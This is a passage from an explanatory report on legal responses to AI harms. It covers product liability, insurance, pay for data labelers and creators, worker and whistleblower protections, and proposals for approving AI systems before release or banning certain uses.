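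The settlement makes piracy expensive but doesn't require developers to pay extra for training on books they have bought. Buying one copy of each of the roughly 480,000 books at $20 would have cost Anthropic about $10 million, plus the cost of scanning them. Under the ruling, a developer that does this can train a model of any size on the books and owe the authors nothing more. This falls well short of what the critics wanted, since they objected to companies using writers' work without consent, even from purchased copies.

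### Europe's new directive

The EU has gone further than the United States in writing software into its product liability law. Its 1985 directive, a type of EU law that each member state has to put into its own legislation, left it unclear whether software was a product. The directive that replaces it, the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), clarifies this in its preamble by treating AI providers as manufacturers, who are liable for defects even without fault.

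The corrected text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies the new rules to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to adopt them, and many may be late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Twelve others had drafts, and five had made no visible progress. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't use the directive directly against a private company.

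The patient with the wrong dose would have a good claim under these rules. The company that built the chatbot would be liable as its manufacturer, and so would the clinic if it had put its own name on the product. The model's developer could be liable for a defective component, unless it proved that the fault lay in the chatbot's design and not in the model. The patient could claim the full amount from any of those liable.

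She would still have to prove that the product was defective and injured her, but the directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and her injury, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that her claim is likely true. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

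The directive addresses much of the critics' objection to disclaimers, because no contract can limit what a company owes an injured person. But companies can still negotiate who ultimately pays. A large developer could require a small chatbot company to reimburse it for any compensation it pays. This would not hurt the patient, but it would shift the cost back to the firm that the critics wanted to protect.

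Two exceptions matter for AI. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. This could excuse a developer whose model fails in a new way, though member states may reject the defense, as Finland does. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any business. If a university gives away a model and a company builds a chatbot on it, only the company is liable.

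The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses by themselves, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool must rely on other laws. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in such cases. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal would have done more for victims of discrimination, whose treatment was one of the critics' main complaints.

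### Bills in the US Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide and let injured people and state attorneys general sue developers for unsafe designs or missing warnings. It would also restrict contracts that limit a developer's liability, much as the critics wanted in Europe.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would protect developers from many lawsuits over tools used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals if they publish information such as a model card. The critics asked for both disclosure and liability, whereas this bill would reduce liability in return for disclosure. That may be reasonable when a surgeon can check the tool's advice, but not if the published information is as vague as most of the training summaries.

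The courts have moved faster than Congress. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (March 2026) noted that rulings could force companies to tighten their safeguards even without new legislation.

### How much harm a developer expects to pay for

Liability does not forbid anyone to train or release a model. Compensation comes after an injury, and the injured person usually has to go to court to get it. A developer will therefore change its conduct in advance only if it expects to pay for enough of the harm.

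Let H be the total harm if something goes wrong, and p the probability that it does. Let s be the share of victims who recover compensation, assuming that each suffers about the same loss, and A the developer's assets. If the accident happens, the victims can claim sH, but they can't collect more than A. Before the accident, the developer therefore expects to pay about:

**p × the smaller of sH and A**

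The expected harm to everyone is p × H, the probability of harm times its size. The developer has a reason to take enough care only if the damages it expects to pay are close to that amount.

Suppose a chatbot gives a million people bad tax advice that costs each of them $1,000. The total harm, H, is $1 billion. Most of them either never discover the mistake or find that a lawyer would cost more than they lost, so only 10% recover their money and the developer pays $100 million. If the error is practically certain, p is 1, and the developer's expected payment is also $100 million.

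Now suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $1,000 billion of harm. The developer has $50 billion, and every victim wins in court, so s is 1. The expected harm is again $1 billion. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected liability is 0.1% of that, or $50 million, which is only a twentieth of the expected harm.

In both cases, a safety measure that cost $80 million and removed the danger would benefit society by more than it cost. The developer would save money by adopting it for the tax chatbot, because it would avoid paying $100 million. To prevent the catastrophe, however, the developer would spend $80 million to save $50 million.

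The two cases also need different remedies. If half of the taxpayers recovered their losses instead of a tenth, the developer would owe five times as much. In the catastrophe, the developer would pay the same whether half of the victims won or all of them did, because either way their claims would far exceed its assets. A small company has even less to lose, since a start-up with $10 million that released the same model would expect to pay only $10,000.

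The formula leaves out some reasons to be careful. Executives may care about their reputations or other people's lives, and a lawsuit costs money even if the company wins. The formula also assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing, so the victims would bear the remaining risk.

In *Bartz*, authors and publishers claimed payment for 440,490 of 482,460 eligible books, or 91.3%, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026). The rate was so high because the court had a list of the books and the administrators could write to their owners, whereas nobody has a list of people who received bad tax advice. The figure also overstates the share of victims who recover money, since Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files and the list left out books that nobody had registered for copyright in time.

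### Harms without a plaintiff

For some harms, s is zero because nobody has a claim. Suppose companies use language models to fill the web with unreliable health articles. Readers find it a little harder to learn which symptoms are serious, and some see a doctor too late. But a reader can't show which article misled him or which model wrote it, and people who merely trust the web less have no injury a court would recognize.

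Courts are wary of claims over such widespread harm even when the defendants are known. Four American school districts sued Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok over the effects of social media on children's mental health. A California appeals court agreed with a lower court that the districts could not pursue claims of negligence and public nuisance, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The kind of injury matters too. A federal court dismissed product liability claims over gambling addiction because New York law requires a physical injury, according to Mondaq.

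Several of the harms the critics list are hard to address through lawsuits. A translator who loses work to ChatGPT usually can't sue OpenAI merely for competing with her, and an islander who loses his home to rising seas can't trace the loss to one training run. The critics might reply that accountability means more than lawsuits, but then a legislature has to find some other measure, such as a tax on emissions or a limit on what companies may build.

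### Repairs

Punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation in order to punish, could make a developer pay for harm to victims who never sue. If only one taxpayer in ten recovers, each one who does would have to receive ten times her loss for the developer to pay for all the harm. For a $1,000 loss, that means $1,000 in compensation and $9,000 in punitive damages. This example is at the limit, because the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, which doesn't include an honest mistake about tax law.

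Copyright law has a simpler solution, which lets an American author claim at least $750 for an infringed book without proving how much money she lost. A legislature could set a similar minimum for other wrongs, such as a chatbot giving away someone's medical records. But fixed sums can add up to an excessive total. At the maximum of $150,000 per book, Anthropic could have owed about $72 billion, and the judge who approved the settlement noted that such a verdict might have run into constitutional limits.

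The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts treat the development of some advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so that developers would be strictly liable. A catastrophe could be too large for a developer to pay for, or leave no courts to make it pay, so he also wanted punitive damages after smaller accidents if the developer had risked such a catastrophe.

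The amounts could be enormous. In the catastrophe example, ordinary liability doesn't cover $950 million of the expected harm. Suppose the same flaw has a one in ten chance of first causing a smaller accident that does $10 million of harm. To make the developer expect to pay that $950 million, a court would have to award $9.5 billion after the smaller accident, or 950 times the harm it did. The developer could afford this, but American courts would probably not allow it without a change in the law. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had never happened, which even experts can't do reliably. And if a system caused a catastrophe without causing a smaller accident first, courts would have no chance to award these damages beforehand.

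Strict liability could drive useful products off the market. A medical chatbot might save a thousand lives for each death it causes, but its developer can't charge for the full value of the lives it saves. If the developer has to pay for every death, it may withdraw a product that does far more good than harm. Courts might also hesitate to treat chatbots like dynamite, because they usually call an activity abnormally dangerous only if it is uncommon, and more than a billion people use AI.

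Compulsory insurance deals with developers' lack of assets to pay for the harm they cause. If the developer in the catastrophe example had to buy $200 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion, a fair premium for the risk would be $200 million. The developer's expected cost would rise from $50 million to $250 million, a quarter of the expected harm. An insurer might also refuse to cover a model until outsiders had tested it. The start-up would have to buy the same cover or not release its model.

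Critics of compulsory insurance worry that it would favor the largest companies, which can afford the premiums. That is a real drawback, but a firm that can't afford to insure a dangerous product leaves its potential victims to bear the risk without compensation. Pricing is a harder problem, because insurers set premiums from past losses and have no record of AI catastrophes. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. The world's insurers probably couldn't fully cover a $1 trillion loss. They would also have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

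## Labor protections: the people who make AI and the people managed or replaced by it

Lawsuits and compulsory insurance would do little for a translator who loses work to ChatGPT. Gebru, Bender and colleagues wanted the law to end exploitative labor practices, but that demand could cover at least four groups of people, and each needs a different rule.

These groups include the data workers who label and check training material, and the novelists, illustrators and other creators whose works developers copied. Many other people don't help make AI, but their employers use it to manage or replace them. Employees of AI companies who learn of a danger may risk their jobs by reporting it.

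| Question | Data workers | Creators | Workers managed or replaced by AI | AI company staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What rule do they need? | Minimum pay and limits on disturbing work | Consent or payment before training | Limits on how employers use AI | Protection when they report a danger |
| Whom does it bind? | Outsourcing firms and the developers that hire them | Developers | Employers in any industry | Developers |
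| What triggers it? | Paying someone to label or check data | Copying a work into the training data | Using software to direct, discipline or replace people | An employee's report |
| What does it forbid or make costly? | Very low pay; long exposure to violent material | Each additional work in the training data | Secret quotas, firing by software, cheap replacement | Punishing or silencing the employee |
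| Who enforces it? | Labor inspectors and courts | Courts, when creators sue | Labor inspectors, and unions through arbitration | Courts and government agencies |

Only the rule for creators could become very expensive as the training data grows, so only that rule is likely to limit a model's size.

### The people who labeled text for ChatGPT

GPT-3 often produced violent, sexist and racist text because it had learned from web pages that contained plenty of it. Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI built a filter that learned to recognize such text from examples that people had to read and label. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that from November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to be labeled by Sama, an outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. Some described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in graphic detail.

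About three dozen people worked on the project and took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Most were junior labelers, with a basic salary of $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 because the material was so explicit. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its offices, benefits and supervisors. Sama also said workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, but wouldn't say which jobs paid that much.

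Perrigo interviewed four of the workers, and all said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a passage he had read. They described the counseling as rare and unhelpful, but Sama said its therapists were available at any time. Three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. Four interviews can't show how common the psychological harm was. The pay figures are firmer because Perrigo also saw payslips and internal documents.

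OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that Sama offered individual counseling and limited workers' exposure to explicit material. Under a law that bound only Sama, this would have been an adequate defense, even though OpenAI chose the texts and agreed to the price.

Three months before this investigation, Williams, Miceli and Gebru had argued in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* that such conditions were normal in the industry. Companies recruited refugees, prisoners and other people with few alternatives, often through contractors. Sama's moderators, who checked Facebook posts for Meta, had 50 seconds to decide whether a video was too violent, however long the video was.

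DAIR and two German institutions then asked data workers to investigate their own industry in a project called the Data Workers' Inquiry. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues describe it in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. Twenty-five data workers from ten countries, including Syria, Venezuela and Kenya, studied their workplaces between 2023 and 2025 and produced 21 reports, comics, films and other works. They described wage theft, insecure jobs and psychological harm. The organizers deliberately recruited people already active in labor organizing, so their experience may not be typical, but similar complaints from so many countries are harder to blame on one bad contractor.

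### What better pay would cost

The Sama contracts were worth about $200,000. At $12.50 an hour, that would buy:

**$200,000 ÷ $12.50 = 16,000 hours**

Suppose OpenAI had raised every worker's take-home pay from $1.32 to $20 an hour, about 15 times as much, and had still paid all of Sama's other costs. The added cost would have been:

**16,000 × ($20 − $1.32) = about $299,000**

Sam Altman said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. The raise would have added less than 0.3% to that. Some estimates are lower, but even at $40 million, the raise would have added about 0.75%.

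OpenAI could also have halved the number of disturbing passages each person read in a day. The same labels would then have taken 32,000 hours. With pay at $20 an hour and Sama's other costs unchanged at $11.18 an hour, the bill would have been about $1 million instead of $200,000. The extra $800,000 is only 0.8% of $100 million.

These figures cover one project, and OpenAI said it paid only about $150,000 because Sama canceled the work early. The filter was for ChatGPT rather than GPT-4, and OpenAI paid other people for other tasks, such as rating a model's answers. If all this work had taken ten times as many hours, the raise would have cost about $3 million, or 3% of GPT-4's training cost, which is noticeable but wouldn't have stopped the training.

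Data work has since become a much larger business. Google reportedly provided about $150 million of the labeling company Scale AI's revenue, according to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. At Sama's prices, that would have bought 12 million hours of work, and raising pay from Sama's wages to $20 an hour would have added about $224 million. The added cost is probably a large overestimate, because some of the work requires experts who already earn more than $20 an hour. Google could afford even this sum, since it spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centers.

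Decent pay would therefore protect data workers without slowing training much. Williams and colleagues argued that companies forbidden to exploit workers could not spread harmful technologies as quickly, but the Sama figures suggest that wages are too small a part of the cost for that. This makes labor law less promising as a way to slow AI, but it strengthens the case for paying the workers decently, because the companies can't plausibly claim that they can't afford it.

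### When the work moves

One objection to higher standards is that companies will take the work elsewhere. Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia used at least 30 outside companies for data work, and that a single client sometimes provided nearly half of a supplier's revenue. Such a client can switch suppliers much more easily than the supplier can replace the client. In 2023, American workers at Appen who rated answers for Google won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later, Google ended its contract with Appen. Google said it wanted to be more efficient, and the timing doesn't prove that the raise was the reason, but other workers may still hesitate to ask for raises.

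In Kenya, a former content moderator sued Meta and its contractor Sama in 2022 over working conditions. Sama stopped moderating content for Meta early the next year, and more than 180 people lost their jobs and sued too. According to TIME, the workers' claims include human trafficking, unfair dismissal and psychological harm, and both companies deny them. Meta argued that it didn't do business in Kenya, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the workers could sue it there.

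Two months later, the government proposed a law that would make the outsourcing company responsible for its employees' claims. *Kenya*, by SOMO, the Dutch research group where Silva works, argues that workers could then sue Sama but not Meta. President William Ruto told Sama's representative at a public meeting that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents the bill more favorably, because an outsourcing firm could no longer escape a claim by saying its client had benefited from the work. Both descriptions could be accurate, but a worker who gains a stronger claim against Sama and loses her claim against Meta is probably worse off, since Meta has far more money and can change the terms of the work. Tech workers challenged the bill in Kenya's High Court in September 2025, according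 to Nderi's *Kenya* (2025).

Meta's content moderation moved to Ghana, according to SOMO. In April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended another contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Thirty former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or roughly $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November, the Kenyan group The Oversight Lab called for compensation and stricter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026).

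Kenya's experience is a good reason to regulate the company that orders the work, wherever the workers live. The European Union could, for example, require any developer that sells a model in Europe to show that everyone who labeled its data earned a minimum wage. A developer could not avoid such a rule by moving the work from Nairobi to Accra. However, inspectors would need to know who did the labeling, and Silva notes that in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to name the services they used. The rule would therefore also have to require developers to disclose who labeled their data.

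An international minimum standard would also help. On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted the first global treaty on work through digital platforms. It sets standards on pay, safety and management by software (Human Rights Watch, 2026) and protects both employees and the self-employed (Eurofound, 2026). National governments still have to ratify it and put it into their own law (Ius Laboris, *ILO adopts global standard on platform work*, 2026). The treaty should cover someone who labels pictures through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but probably not someone who does the same job in Sama's office under an ordinary employment contract.

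Workers have also organized without waiting for governments. Kenyan labelers have formed the Data Labelers Association, and in January 2026 workers in Dublin who train AI for Meta through the contractor Covalen struck for union recognition and better pay. Organizing is risky, though. In 2025, the contractor GlobalLogic reportedly fired Americans who worked on Google's Gemini models after they complained about pay and conditions.

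### Automating the labelers

A different objection is that the jobs will soon disappear, because models can already label text and grade each other's answers. People still do a lot of this work, and they increasingly test chatbots after release, for example to see whether they will explain how to hurt someone. In a film trailer that Democracy Now! broadcast, Uma Rani says that every kind of AI needs "an army of workers" behind it. That may not stay true as models improve. But if developers need fewer workers, paying those workers properly will cost even less, and automation doesn't compensate anyone for harm the job has already done.

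Better pay doesn't help workers who have been laid off. When Sama dropped OpenAI's project, most of the labelers moved to lower-paid work and lost the $70 bonus, while others lost their jobs. Perrigo quotes one who had told managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families". Laid-off workers need severance pay or help finding another job, and the developer could contribute to both.

### Paying for the training text

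Paying everyone who wrote the training text would cost far more than paying the labelers. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to have people write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed that a person writes 30 words a minute, without stopping to think or edit, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. They ignored quality, so a word in a physics textbook costs the same as a word in an advertisement.

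At that speed, a person writes 1,800 words an hour, so a thousand words cost about $2.14 and a 70,000-word novel costs $150. Kandpal and Raffel deliberately estimated low. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost about $86,000 by their method, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce.

Even at these prices, the text for each model they studied would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. For GPT-4, it would have cost 300 times as much. Of ten companies that train large models, eight would have owed more than a tenth of their annual revenue for the text, and three would have owed more than all of it.

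A developer doubling its training text from 15 trillion to 30 trillion tokens would need about 11 trillion more words, at three quarters of a word per token. At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, those words would cost about $24 billion. Few companies could pay that, so a law requiring payment at that rate would restrict training more than any of the critics' other labor or transparency demands.

Developers probably don't owe writers this much. Nobody has to write the text again, and most of the writers had other reasons for writing it. Many would let developers use an old blog post for far less than the cost of their time. Some would want more. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books pays about 20 times Kandpal and Raffel's price for a novel.

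Kandpal and Raffel also give the case against any payment. An engineer who learns a technique from a blog post and earns a promotion doesn't owe the blogger a share of her raise, so perhaps a company that trains a model on the post owes the blogger nothing either. The comparison is less convincing when the model competes with the blogger. One engineer who learns to write similar posts hardly affects the blogger's income, but a model can write thousands of them a day.

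A payment rule also has practical problems. Most web pages don't name their author in a form that software can read, so developers often wouldn't know whom to pay. Developers might instead use text that is out of copyright or free to reuse, and collections of such text already contain hundreds of billions of words or more. If only the richest companies could afford to pay, the law would worsen the concentration of power that the critics complained about.

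For these reasons, Kandpal and Raffel suggest studying royalties, under which creators would receive a share of what a model earns. Royalties would restrict training much less than payment in advance would, because the developer could train on as much text as it liked and pay only if customers bought the product.

### Workers managed by software

Adrienne Williams drove a delivery van for Amazon before she joined DAIR. An app scored the drivers, and fastening a seat belt up to 300 times a day was enough to put them behind schedule. Williams and colleagues recount that she and other drivers buckled their belts behind their backs so the monitoring system would register them as fastened. In 2021, 18.3 of every 100 Amazon drivers in the United States suffered an injury, nearly 40% more than the year before. The main problem was the schedule the software enforced, so it could be dangerous without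 being very intelligent.

California has regulated such targets in warehouses since 2022. Large warehouse employers must tell workers what their quotas are and can't punish them for missing a quota that leaves no time for meal breaks or the bathroom. The law covers warehouse workers, so it probably wouldn't help a delivery driver.

The EU's Platform Work Directive would help some drivers. It covers companies that organize work through an app or website, such as Uber, and includes online data work that people do in the EU. It bars these companies from using software to process data about a worker's emotional state or to predict whether he will join a union. A person must decide whether to close a worker's account, much as proposed bans on fully automated firing would require for other employees, and the worker can demand an explanation. The EU adopted the directive in 2024, and member states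 had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so it has hardly been tested.

Both laws restrict only what an employer does with an AI system. Companies can still buy any system they like, and developers can keep training larger models without breaking either law.

### The Writers Guild agreement

Limits on automated management don't help people whose employers no longer need them. The best-known attempt to deal with replacement is a union contract. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and the studios then agreed to several rules on AI.

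Under the agreement, a studio can't treat AI as a writer, or use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's pay or credit. If a studio asks a chatbot for a first draft and hires a writer to improve it, the chatbot's draft doesn't count as an earlier script, so she earns the fee for writing a new script rather than the lower fee for a rewrite. The studio must also tell her if any material it gives her came from AI, and it can't require her to use a program such as ChatGPT.

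The agreement lets writers use AI if the studio consents, and it lets studios generate as many AI drafts as they want. It doesn't guarantee that studios will hire as many writers as before. The two sides also left open whether studios may train AI on the writers' scripts, and the guild reserved the right to object. So the agreement mainly removes a financial reason for replacing writers. It doesn't restrict what OpenAI trains, because OpenAI isn't a party to it.

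But such contracts cover few people. The guild represented about 11,500 writers in the negotiations, and only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. Most translators are freelancers, and American competition law generally prevents freelancers from setting their prices together. Contracts also expire, and the guild's ran only until May 2026.

Governments can help cover workers whom union agreements leave out. Several European countries extend some union agreements to an entire industry, including companies that never signed them. A legislature could also write a useful clause into law, for example by requiring clients to tell translators when the draft they are correcting came from a machine. This wouldn't restore translators' old rates, but they would know what the job involved before agreeing on a price.

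Williams and colleagues put more hope in cooperation between workers. Highly paid engineers are harder to replace than labelers, so they can take more risks on the labelers' behalf. But their main example shows that engineers and designers can lose their jobs too. Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two Amazon designers, kept their jobs after helping to organize a climate protest, but Amazon fired them in 2020 after their group invited office staff to hear warehouse workers describe their conditions. The federal labor board found the firings illegal, and Amazon later settled with both women.

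### Staff who report dangers

Gebru's departure from Google had already shown the critics how little protection AI researchers have when their employers dislike their findings. People who worry about extinction have the same complaint. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing valuable shares. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The next month, current and former employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed it.

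California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected some of these employees since January 2026. It covers only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and bars developers of the largest models from punishing them for reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to a manager able to deal with it. The largest companies must also give staff a way to report such risks anonymously. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as biological weapons or a model that escapes control.

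This would not have helped Gebru, because none of the harms in the Stochastic Parrots paper meets that definition. The law addresses the fears behind the extinction statement much better than it addresses the critics' concerns.

Other laws and proposals offer broader protection. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, and it can protect a contractor's staff as well as the developer's own. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would also cover contractors and protect reports of substantial dangers to public safety or health, even if nobody had broken a law.

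Protection for contractors matters because they sometimes see a problem first. In February 2022, OpenAI asked Sama to collect violent and sexual images. Sama told Perrigo that the later instructions included illegal categories, that its team in East Africa immediately raised concerns, and that it then ended the project. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and that it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. If Sama had instead fired the workers who complained, California's new law would not have protected them, because they didn't work for OpenAI and the danger they reported was not a catastrophe as the law defines it.

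## Proof of safety before release, banned uses and limits on ownership

Three American groups wanted to make AI companies convince the government that a system was not harmful before releasing it, rather than leave employees who report a danger to persuade someone to act. The AI Now Institute, the campaign group Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) jointly published *Zero Trust AI Governance* on 10 August 2023 (Accountable Tech, 2023). The name comes from computer security, where a "zero trust" network checks every user instead of assuming that some are safe. According to EPIC, Barack Obama put the proposal on a reading list about AI that autumn.

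### Three principles

The groups wanted agencies to start by enforcing existing laws. A bank whose software rejects women because of their sex breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whether or not the software counts as AI. The AI Now Institute and its partners also praised the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, for making companies delete algorithms built on illegally collected data. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to delete such algorithms after collecting children's data through a weight-loss app. A developer that has spent $100 million training a model would probably fear deletion more than a fine. The settlement over pirated books was milder, since Anthropic had to destroy the files but could keep its models.

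Where new laws were necessary, the groups wanted simple bans that officials could easily enforce. They distrusted rules that rely mainly on audits, especially if the company audits itself or hires the auditor. An inspector enforcing a ban on facial recognition in shops only has to find out whether a shop uses it, while an auditor would have to judge whether the shop uses it fairly, perhaps from data the shop supplies.

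Finally, the groups wanted companies to bear the burden of proof "at each phase of the AI system lifecycle". At present, a company can generally sell a hiring program until someone shows that it discriminates, but under the groups' rule the company would first have to show that it doesn't.

### Banned uses

The groups wanted to prohibit five uses of AI completely:

- recognizing emotions, or inferring someone's state of mind from their face, voice or body
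- predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast crimes or offenders
- identifying people from a distance, for example by facial recognition in public places
- social scoring, which rates people on their general behavior
- hiring, firing or managing workers entirely by software

For generative AI, they also proposed bans on spreading sexual deepfakes without consent, deceiving people to keep them from voting, and impersonating someone to commit fraud. Someone who shared a pornographic deepfake of a classmate would break the law even if they had labeled it as fake.

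These bans mostly apply to whoever uses a system, such as an employer or a police department. They don't depend on the size of the model, so a shop could break the law with a face scanner that runs on a laptop, while OpenAI could train a model a hundred times larger than GPT-4 without breaking it.

The EU's AI Act has banned some of the same uses since February 2025, but with exceptions. It prohibits emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may still scan faces in public to search for a kidnapped child. That exception is easy to defend, but someone has to decide which searches qualify, and the American groups hoped to avoid that sort of judgment.

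The groups' proposed ban on certain uses of data might restrict training more. It would stop companies from processing sensitive data, such as health records, except as strictly necessary for a service the person has requested. Their definition of sensitive data came from a federal privacy bill that mostly exempted publicly available information. A developer could probably still copy public web pages, but an email company could not train a chatbot on its customers' emails to their doctors.

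### Separating cloud companies from AI

Developers that don't own enough computing power rent it from cloud companies. In 2023, the AI Now Institute and its partners put the cloud market at $500 billion and said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had captured it. All three also sold AI. The groups wanted to ban dominant cloud companies from owning large commercial AI products or profiting from a stake in them.

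Critics who proposed limits on ownership compared them to older rules for railroads, banks and telephone companies. In 1906, Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. A railroad that also owned coal mines could otherwise charge rival mines more or leave their coal waiting. In the same way, Google could give its own models the best chips and make competitors wait.

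Under the proposal, Google would have to separate its models from its cloud business, and Microsoft would have to sell its stake in OpenAI. Competition authorities and courts could enforce this. But an independent OpenAI could still rent as many chips as it could pay for, and a company that built data centers only for its own models would not count as a cloud provider, so it could keep both.

The rule might slow training indirectly, because cloud companies have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic, though other investors could replace them. The groups also hoped that separation would stop companies from rushing unsafe products to market. This is less certain, since independent developers would still compete with one another and, without a rich parent company, might feel more pressure to earn money quickly.

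### Approval before release

Of the three proposals, requiring proof of safety before release would restrict developers most. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. Under pre-release approval, the regulator makes that decision just before the product reaches the public.

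This differs from a license to train, which Sam Altman had suggested to the Senate in May 2023. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes him as wanting an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities".

| Question | Pre-release approval | License to train | Audit after release | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Companies that want to offer a system | Developers planning a large training run | Companies whose system is already in use | AI laboratories |
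| What triggers it? | Bringing the system to market | Starting a run above a threshold | A fixed date or a complaint | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 |
| What does it forbid or make costly? | Release without enough evidence | Training without permission | Leaving faults for an auditor to find | All such training, however careful the developer is |
| Who enforces it? | A regulator that can refuse | A regulator that can see who uses large amounts of computing power | Auditors, with a regulator behind them | The laboratories, or governments if they fail |

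The AI Now Institute and its partners modeled their proposal on drug approval. A drug company tests a compound on animals, asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it on people, and then runs three phases of trials. About one in ten drugs that enter these trials is approved. If the company later makes significant changes to an approved drug, it has to apply again.

An AI developer would likewise have to identify foreseeable harms, explain how it would reduce them, and show that its product works as advertised. The regulator could order further tests or changes before approving the product, and would publish a version of the documents in a federal database. After release, outside auditors would check every year how the product affects civil rights and privacy.

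Requiring this proof could keep a model off the market for much longer than six months, or permanently if the evidence never satisfied the regulator. Drug trials usually take years, and the FDA then aims to review an ordinary new drug within ten months. The groups said AI regulation would have to be faster and more flexible than drug regulation, but they set no deadline.

### What "each phase" would mean

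Whether the rule would also restrict training depends on how a legislature interpreted "each phase". If training needed its own approval, the developer would need a license from the regulator before starting. If the developer only had to keep evidence from each phase and hand it over at the end, it could train whatever it liked and use the result inside the company.

The milder reading fits the text better. *Zero Trust AI Governance* calls its demands "pre-deployment requirements" and says that developers must account for harms before deployment. The comparison with drugs also supports this reading, since a company needs the FDA's permission to give a new molecule to a patient but not to make it in the laboratory.

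Carpenter and Ezell raise a good argument for the stricter reading. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but someone could steal a model before its developer applies to release it. They therefore ask whether large training runs, and even the operation of large data centers, should need approval too.

The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill in Congress, goes in that direction. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Laboratories would need the department's permission to work on "advanced" AI, a term it could redefine as the technology changed. The worst offenders could spend 20 years in prison. The bill is much closer to the pause letter than to anything the three groups wrote.

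### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The AI Now Institute later brought together doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and former officials to ask whether AI needed an FDA. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports that many answered "No, at least not in that exact form".

The main difficulty with approving AI the way drugs are approved is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use, so a regulator can't list everything it would have to test. A regulator can test whether a blood pressure pill lowers blood pressure, or whether software finds cancer in X-rays, because each has a stated purpose. The AI Now Institute concluded that approval suits finished applications better than the general-purpose models behind them. For those models, it wanted at least compulsory documentation, and suggested borrowing from financial regulators, who look for risks to the whole system.

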